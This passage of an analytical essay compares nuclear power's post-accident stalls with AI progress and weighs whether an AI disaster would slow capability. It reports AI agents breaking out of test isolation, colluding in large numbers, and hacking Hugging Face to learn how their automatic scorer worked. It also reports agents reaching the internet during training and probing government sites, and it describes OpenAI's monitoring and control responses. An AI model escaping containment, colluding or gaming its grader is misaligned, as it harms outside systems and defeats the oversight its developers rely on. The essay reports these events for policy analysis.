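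American restarts depend more on demand from data centres. Two of the three plants have contracts with technology companies, which will pay extra for large amounts of carbon-free electricity. Climate policy matters here mainly because it has created customers with emissions targets. Japan's government also expects data centres to raise demand, and its 2025 energy plan is to use existing reactors as much as possible.

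### Public opinion and fading memory

People may also have forgotten the accidents. If so, support for nuclear power should be low after each accident and rise as the years pass. Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour using nuclear energy to generate electricity, most recently in 2025. Most of the figures below come from its *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

| Year | In favour | Years since the last major accident |
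|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% | 8 (Chernobyl) |
| 2001 | Evenly divided | 15 |
| 2010 | 62% | 24 |
| 2016 | 44% | 5 (Fukushima) |
| 2023 | 55% | 12 |
| 2025 | 61% | 14 |

Fukushima may not explain the fall in support for nuclear power between 2010 and 2016, and fading memories of the accident may not explain the recovery since. Supporters still outnumbered opponents every time Gallup asked between 2011 and 2015, when the accident was fresh, and a majority turned against nuclear power only in 2016. Gallup attributed this to cheap gas that year, which left people seeing less need for other sources of energy. Support also fell between 1994 and 2001, even as Chernobyl receded into the past.

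Age provides another test of whether opposition fades with memory, since people under 35 are too young to remember Chernobyl. Gallup (2026) found that in March 2026, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 34 opposed a nuclear plant in their own area, compared with 59% of those aged 55 and over, which fits that idea. But only 40% of the younger group wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 44% of the older group, a difference small enough to be chance. Pew Research Center found a clearer gap in the same direction among Republicans, with 61% of those under 30 in favour of expanding nuclear power and 75% of those aged 65 and over.

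Memory therefore seems to affect whether people want a reactor nearby more than whether they want reactors at all. A majority still opposes a local plant, though the share fell from 63% in 2001 to 53% in 2026.

American opinion of nuclear power has improved quickly in recent years. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), a record 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019. But high support is not enough to get reactors built. Overall support was slightly higher in 2010 than it is now, and of the projects from that period, only Vogtle was completed.

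### Lost suppliers and skills

A country that stops building reactors loses the companies that make large components, the workers who know how to install them and the regulators who know how to license them. Lifting a ban does not bring these back. France connected Flamanville 3 in 2024 after 17 years of construction, its first new reactor since 1999. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland took 18 years. China connected Zhangzhou 2 in 2025 after 62 months. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) attributes that speed to building standard designs one after another.

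Reactor construction has moved to the countries that never stopped building. Green reports that Chinese or Russian companies were responsible for 51 of the 52 reactors whose construction began between 2020 and 2025. In mid-2026 Russia was building 22 reactors abroad, while all other exporters combined were building four. A European government that lifts its ban but does not want to buy from Russia or China has very few experienced suppliers to choose from.

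Even a restart can run into these losses. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that an owner has to bring back trained workers, catch up on maintenance, find fuel and get the licence restored. He considers this straightforward, though there is a lot to keep track of.

The evidence that lost skills also raised Vogtle's cost is weaker. Couture and van de Wiel note that 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977, when the industry was at its busiest, cost 2.1 to 3.8 times their first estimates after adjusting for inflation. Vogtle's overrun was within that range. American builders were bad at predicting costs before the stall, so regaining their old experience would not necessarily make reactors affordable. The long delays at Flamanville and Olkiluoto are better evidence of lost skills, since Western reactors took about a third as long to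 build in the 1960s. Those early reactors were smaller and had to meet fewer safety rules, which accounts for some of the difference.

### Announcements and construction starts

Thirty-eight countries have endorsed a pledge to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) projects that capacity could reach 1,457 gigawatts by then, more than 200 gigawatts above the target. But the association's figures also show that, to meet the pledge, builders would have to start about six times as many reactors each year by the mid-2030s as they do now.

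The economist John Quiggin argues that the pledge has so far produced only one final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell C in Britain (nuclear-news' *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, 2026). That may be too harsh, because builders have recently started work on reactors in Canada and Hungary, which also signed. But both countries had been planning those reactors before the pledge.

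Green, an anti-nuclear campaigner, makes the fullest case against a revival, using figures from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report for 2026. The record nuclear output of 2025 depended on China, and output elsewhere was 14% below its 2006 level. Nuclear power supplied 8.8% of the world's electricity, half its peak share. Renewable energy received almost 20 times as much investment as nuclear power in 2025, and solar panels alone generated more electricity than reactors.

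Couture and van de Wiel add that a solar farm takes 6 to 12 months to build and a new reactor takes 125 to 213 months. The reactor range fits recent Western projects better than Chinese ones, which often take about half as long. According to nuclear-news' *Gap between renewables and nuclear widens* (2026), Mycle Schneider, who coordinates the status report, calls China the only country significantly expanding its nuclear programme and points out that even China added 120 times as much solar capacity as nuclear capacity in a year.

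Supporters can point to the 73 reactors under construction in mid-2026, the most since 1987. In the past four decades, only 2009 and 2010 had more construction starts than 2025. Green accepts that if this pace continues, nuclear power will grow slowly instead of stagnating.

A simple calculation shows where that growth would be. If builders start the same number of reactors every year, the fleet eventually settles at

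reactors in operation = starts per year × years each reactor runs.

The status report counts 12 starts in 2025, one more than the association does, and nine of them were in China. If every reactor runs for 60 years, 12 starts a year would eventually support a fleet of 720, far more than the 411 operating in mid-2026. But three starts a year outside China would support only 180 reactors there, or 240 if each ran for 80 years, and well over 300 operate there now.

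Construction starts outside China would have to rise to more than five a year to keep the number of reactors outside China from shrinking. That may happen, since builders started eight reactors worldwide in the first half of 2026, including the ones in Canada and Hungary. Running existing reactors longer will also hide the shortage of new ones for a while, because more than a third of the world's reactors are already at least 41 years old and many have permission to run until they are 60.

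## What AI's own accidents have changed so far

The nuclear stalls lasted for decades. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has announced two general pauses in training after accidents, and neither lasted more than about two weeks. By December 2026, AI's accidents had changed how OpenAI trains its models and helped put the company in court, but there is little sign that they had slowed progress in the most capable AI systems.

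### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own using software tools, and reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent should have been sealed off from the internet and from the other agents, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models.

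Three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

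OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They looked mostly at 7–13 July, so they did not examine earlier incidents or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

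OpenAI had some warning. An internal service that its agents were misusing failed on 4 July, and the company began treating this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Three days later it started the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th and made it public on the 21st, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*.

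OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", a term AI policy writers use for a harm or near miss that falls short of catastrophe but might prompt strong action. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also called it a warning shot and thought it might be the last one we get.

The main model involved was never meant for release. OpenAI concludes in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. But Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that AI companies run models internally without those safeguards, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had already released.

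Models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, after Anthropic accidentally left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The August pause

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from doing research in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

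OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The largest run OpenAI had planned was still on hold, but smaller runs continued.

The break-in may not have caused all of this. OpenAI also cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Astra had no part in the break-in, so OpenAI might have slowed down that summer even if the agents had not broken in.

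The new safeguards will probably be a bigger burden than the pause, because they continue after it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. If both run on a fixed supply of chips, about 83% of that supply is left for the work. Adding the monitoring resembles a backfit at a nuclear plant, except that OpenAI did not have a half-built plant standing idle in the meantime.

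Any delay to Astra's release was short. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards for release. By December an updated version was among the strongest models available to the public.

### The September halt

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff had to pause the work if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm.

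Early reports suggested a different cause for the pause, which became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the two announcements together. In one case, agents found keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. The dates in OpenAI's later account fit the chatbot incident much better, since the halt began on the day of that incident.

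OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### New rules for training

On 28 September, while the halt was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's long-term aim is for this documentation to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October the company ended live internet access during frontier training.

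OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brought together the new rules. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and tests it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Lets staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
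| Public release | Offers it to customers | The same training and filters, plus investigations of misuse |

OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI's *Control Room*). That system alone would probably have done little in September, because most of the delay seems to have come before anyone decided to stop the job. Training jobs now also stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, which addresses that delay more directly.

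These are the company's own rules, and it can change them. In August the federal government's review of new models was still voluntary, according to Axios.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading the public and of developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta describes the Hugging Face hack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

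OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That argument may help the company in court, but it also supports rules that cover every lab. For now, California is acting against one company, as it did with Cruise, and the suit is too recent to have changed how anyone trains a model.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot, which they say has harmed children and given dangerous medical advice. Those cases concern a product on the market, so they are more likely to affect what OpenAI releases than what it can build.

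### Public opposition and data centres

Many people disliked AI before the break-in. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI's chips, also began before the break-in and has mostly been about electricity bills, water and noise. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, reported in 2025 that opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects over about two years and delayed another $46 billion. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data centres for a year.

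These figures do not show that opponents reduced total construction. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer refused in one county can apply in another. Even a successful campaign would take time to reduce the amount of compute in use, because a data centre that a council refuses today would not have opened for a year or more.

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres. This would prevent developers from moving their projects elsewhere in the country. But a federal pause would be very hard to pass without the support of President Trump, who told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

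Some of the pressure for a slowdown now comes from the industry. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for one, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to help set the pace by changing companies' incentives and making it easier to monitor them. Nuclear companies did not ask for anything similar after Three Mile Island. OpenAI may be sincerely worried, but a leading company also has less to lose from a slowdown if its rivals have to slow down too.

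### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the US aviation regulator also grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported that the failures drew attention to AI, although the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or that the failures were linked. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

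AI may still have contributed indirectly. Organisations were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and a rushed fix can break something else. The US director of national intelligence blamed the security agency's outage on such fixes.

It is hard to say whether that makes it an AI accident. The flaws existed before AI found them, and leaving them alone might have been more dangerous. But the public may not make such distinctions and could blame AI for an outage it did not cause, much as mad cow disease helped opponents of modified crops. Conversely, investigators can easily miss AI's part in a failure when the immediate cause is an ordinary software repair.

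### Whether progress slowed

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

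The estimate makes a general stall very unlikely, but it can't show that the accidents had no effect. It does not cover OpenAI, where the pauses took place, and progress can speed up and still be slower than it would have been without them.

Suppose that OpenAI was also moving at twice its earlier pace. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all work had stopped on those days, the company would still have worked on 159 of the 184 days in the second half of 2026, making as much progress as in 318 days at the old pace. Without the pauses, it would have made 368 days' worth. A comparison with earlier years would show record speed but miss the 50 days' worth of progress lost to the pauses.

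The actual loss could be smaller, because much of the research continued, or larger, because OpenAI kept its biggest run on hold and now uses computation for monitoring. Anthropic has since announced a delay to its next training run.

### Models withheld from release

Accidents and safety concerns may have had more effect on releases. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. The doubts about safe release are employees' opinions, and some of those employees thought the problems could be fixed. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

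Withholding a model limits its deployment, but unreleased models are still part of the capability frontier. An airship is of little use to its owner if nobody may board it, but a company can benefit from an AI model without customers by using it to write code and run experiments for the next one.

OpenAI's research projects can also be larger than anything it offers the public. According to 日本時事新聞, the company combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

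Keeping a model private does not remove the danger either, as Anthropic told Axios. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing internal tests, and most of the work came from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

Holding back releases for long enough could still slow research, because customers help pay for the chips. BASF ended work on crops for European fields once it could no longer expect to sell them. AI companies have more reason to continue than BASF did, because they can use their unreleased models for some of the research.

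## Whether a larger AI disaster would slow capability

OpenAI's accidents in 2026 delayed its training by a few weeks at most. A disaster that killed many people or shut down a power grid could cause a longer delay. People who write about such a disaster mostly argue over whether the public and governments would respond. But even a strong response might not slow the capability frontier, because AI companies can keep improving models they aren't allowed to sell.

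### Predictions of a Hindenburg or a Chernobyl

In February 2026, Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge said that the airship was "a dead technology from that point on" after the Hindenburg fire, and that AI faced a real risk of a similar moment. Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, gives two of Wooldridge's examples: a deadly software update for self-driving cars, and a bad AI decision that brings down a major company. Wooldridge thinks commercial pressure has put AI on the market before anyone has tested it thoroughly enough.

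Either event could ruin the company responsible, but other AI companies would have little reason to stop. A deadly software update would probably hurt one carmaker, much as the San Francisco collision hurt Cruise. Wooldridge's main worry is chatbots that sound human and encourage users' delusions. OpenAI has said that more than half a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of psychosis. This harm is great, but it happens to one user at a time, so it is unlikely to shock the public the way a burning airship did.

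In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* that one large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could stall American innovation and leave the country behind its competitors. A national slowdown is more plausible than the end of the whole technology, and something similar happened to nuclear power, where construction moved to China and Russia. But if AI followed that course, frontier capability would keep advancing in another country.

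CNAS also cites an estimate that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% drop in reactor construction worldwide. That estimate is at the high end of a disputed range, and Csereklyei found no worldwide effect.

### Hopes and doubts about warning shots

Some people who want AI to develop more slowly find Three Mile Island encouraging. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were both about 45%, even though very little radiation had escaped. These people think a fairly small AI accident could also change many minds, especially if campaigners already had allies and a proposal. American and German opponents of nuclear power belonged to larger political movements, while French opponents had no such support and failed to stop construction.

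The accident is good evidence that public opinion can change quickly, but much weaker evidence that such a change stops a technology, because American reactor orders had collapsed four years earlier.

Other writers on AI safety expect warning shots to fail. A near miss does little damage, so people who already think AI is safe can treat it as proof that they were right. The cause of an accident may also be unclear. Suppose an AI system that ran intensive care machines let thousands of patients die to save money. The first reports might blame a power cut at one hospital and faulty software at another. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would already believe a different explanation.

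A pandemic would be even harder to trace. Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from, and investigators of an AI-assisted outbreak would also have to show that somebody had used AI to make the virus.

Even if everyone agreed that AI had caused a disaster, governments might respond by buying more of it. After a cyberattack, they would want better AI to find flaws in their own systems. If AI-controlled drones won a battle, other armies would want them too. People could also get used to AI incidents that gradually became more serious.

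The first large test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Six days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) argued that AI's capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to control them. That month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI if necessary. The break-in may have led some of them to sign, but the statement's main concern is that AI may soon automate AI research, which already worried many signatories.

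### Which disasters led to international agreements

The employees want an international effort because companies and countries face pressure not to slow down alone. Earlier disasters suggest when countries act together.

| Event | International result | Did it restrict the technology or product? |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews of nuclear plants | No |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, it phased out 98% of ozone-depleting chemicals |
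| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties within five months | No |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Stronger rules on reporting outbreaks | No |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Treaty on preparing for pandemics, 2025 | No |

Five conditions seem to make an agreement more likely: an established international body, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready solution. Chernobyl met all five. The radioactive fallout was traceable to a Soviet reactor and reached many countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft a treaty. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new organisation during the Cold War.

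COVID-19 led to only a weak treaty because some of the conditions were missing. Countries argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate the treaty, which has no means of enforcement and which the United States has not joined.

AI currently meets few of the conditions under which accidents have slowed other technologies. It has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United States and China each fear falling behind the other. An AI disaster could easily cross borders, but its cause might be much harder to trace than the source of nuclear fallout.

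The Chernobyl treaties are also weaker evidence than their quick adoption suggests. They require countries to warn one another about nuclear accidents and set rules for helping afterwards, but they do not limit reactor construction. An equally quick AI treaty might require companies to report escaped agents without limiting what they train.

The Montreal Protocol is the only agreement in the table that restricted production. The chemical industry had resisted regulation for ten years, but by the mid-1980s DuPont had developed profitable replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, and it came to support a ban. AI companies have no safer product that would earn them as much as a more capable model. One successful case is also very little to generalise from.

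### How a disaster could slow research

A national government could act without a treaty. Investors and employees could also act, even without government involvement. The table compares the main ways a disaster might slow AI research. The timings are rough judgements.

| Response | Effect on research inside AI companies | Time before research slows |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models | Indirect, through lost revenue | A year or more |
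| Lawsuits and higher insurance costs | Indirect, unless a court orders changes | Years |
| Loss of customers and investors | Less money for chips and staff | Months to years |
| Limits on new data centres or chips | Slower growth in compute | A year or more |
| Licences for training | Can stop training directly | Days, once a law is in force |
| Staff leaving | Fewer people to do the research | Weeks |

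Governments can withdraw models from sale quickly. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026). But a release ban would slow research only if it lasted long enough to reduce spending on chips.

Lawsuits take longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants new AI laws to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

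The implant lawsuits of the 1990s hurt implant makers by driving away suppliers such as DuPont, which could easily give up the implant business. Chip makers are unlikely to leave AI in the same way. Nvidia, for example, gets most of its revenue from AI chips. Insurers could refuse to renew an AI company's policy after a disaster, but a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute could probably cover large losses itself.

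Investors have not punished caution so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced a training delay in November 2026, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a disaster. Even if they stopped investing, data centres under construction would probably keep opening for a while, much as American utilities kept finishing reactors after they stopped ordering new ones. Limits on new data centres would take effect just as slowly, because existing ones could keep running.

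Training licences would act fastest. Amodei has proposed letting the government block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their sale. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is a temporary halt to improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A milder rule would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for everything else.

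A licensing law also has to define which models need a licence, and that has become harder. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the threshold had also left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower.

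Staff could slow research without waiting for any law. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If a tenth of a company's researchers left after a disaster, its progress would slow by about 6%, since 0.9^0.55 ≈ 0.94. The slowdown would be larger if the best researchers left and smaller if AI was already doing much of the work. Those who left might also join a competitor, in which case progress at the frontier would slow very little.

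### What would happen if compute stopped growing

If a disaster led to a complete freeze on the amount of compute available for AI, it would stop one source of growth in capability. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Algorithmic progress is another source, because it lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that it makes training about six times as efficient each year.

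If compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve sixfold, the combined gain is 24-fold a year. With compute frozen, only the sixfold gain remains. These gains multiply from year to year, so logarithms give the right comparison:

pace remaining = ln 6 ÷ ln 24 = 1.79 ÷ 3.18 ≈ 56%.

A thousandfold combined gain would therefore take about 46 months instead of 26. Progress would slow considerably but not stall the way American reactor orders did.

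The fourfold figure is only illustrative, because it measures spending rather than training compute. Chips become cheaper for the same performance, so compute grows faster than spending, but companies also use much of that compute to serve customers. If the compute used to train the best models had been only doubling each year, a freeze would leave 72% of the earlier pace.

The calculation also depends on algorithms improving just as fast without more compute, which is probably wrong because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026).

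A freeze on research compute would not slow algorithmic progress at first, because researchers would still have the chips they had before. But new ideas tend to get harder to find, so steady progress requires growing inputs. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of the eventual slowdown. If labour and research compute had been growing equally fast, freezing compute would remove 45% of the growth in their combined input, and algorithmic progress would eventually slow from sixfold to about 2.7-fold a year (6^0.55 ≈ 2.7).

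| | Compute growth a year | Algorithmic gain a year | Share of original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 4-fold | 6-fold | 100% |
| Freeze, with algorithms unaffected | None | 6-fold | 56% |
| Freeze, with algorithms slowed as above | None | 2.7-fold | 31% |
| Freeze, with no algorithmic progress at all | None | None | 0% |

The true figure could be below 31% if many new methods work well only in large training runs, because researchers could not do runs that large under a freeze. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how companies seem to measure their progress.

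The figure could also be higher, because AI is taking over more of the research. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much. In the formula, better AI counts as more labour, which could keep growing even if the number of chips stayed the same.

Researchers disagree about how much of the recent speed-up came from AI labour. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers became more productive would also have bought them more chips. If he is right, limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's estimate suggests.

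Reducing research compute would work faster than freezing it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a policy that cuts capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20% and moves much of the rest to serving customers. By Tadepalli's formula, this would immediately slow algorithmic progress by about 42%, from sixfold to under threefold a year. Companies would have a strong motive to disguise research as other work. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6%, but no one has really tested the approach.

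### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No accident had prompted the delay.

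Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the pause as delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The modelled effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they improve by about 23% in six weeks, so a training run that starts in January can get about 23% more out of the same compute than one that started in November. Anthropic can also keep improving the models it already has. Some progress is still lost because the next model will start helping with research later.

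Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering Anthropic's place among those companies, while Lifland was considering when the first dangerous model will appear. Anthropic could lose its place through a six-week delay that barely changes when that model appears.

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland and two other forecasters used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these waits would delay several milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) provides a second set of estimates.

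| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60–90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A two-week wait slows progress more than a six-week training delay because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research late, which delays the next one, and the delays add up. However, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model.

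If a disaster led to a pause like Anthropic's, the pause would hardly slow capability. To slow it more, a pause would have to stop experiments, as the American funding pause did for some virus research, or repeatedly keep researchers from using new models.

Even a limit that worked could lose much of its effect once it was lifted. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but point out that companies could keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. When the limit ended, they could apply several months of discoveries at once and return close to the original trend.

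Western nuclear plant builders lost skills and suppliers during the industry's long stall, but an AI pause of a few months would leave researchers with a stock of untried ideas. A ten-year halt might be more like the nuclear case, since researchers would find other jobs and chip makers would find other customers.

### Rival states, copied models and military use

Like nuclear power, AI depends on a few suppliers and large sites. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. A government that controlled the chips would have the kind of power over AI that the United States once had over airships through its control of helium.

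That power weakens as training becomes more efficient. A chip that does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need about 3,200 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so 13,000 such chips could finish it in three months. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 1,300 chips to finish in the same time. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had described only most of its models, and that the most capable ones may have used more compute. Even if he is right, rivals could later match those models with less.

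A copied model is also much harder to shut down than a reactor. Germany could close a plant and be sure it would produce no more electricity, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model in another country. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) made a similar comparison in *Viewpoint*, before the current models existed, noting that reactors require scarce resources while many AI models are freely available online.

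Rival states pose a larger problem. Italy could give up nuclear power without worrying that France would use its reactors to overtake it militarily. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American halt that lasted longer could give China the lead. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years, so he wants an international agreement.

An American slowdown would also slow China to some extent. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have less to copy. A short halt is therefore less risky for the United States than one would expect from the size of its lead, though China would still have its own researchers and chips.

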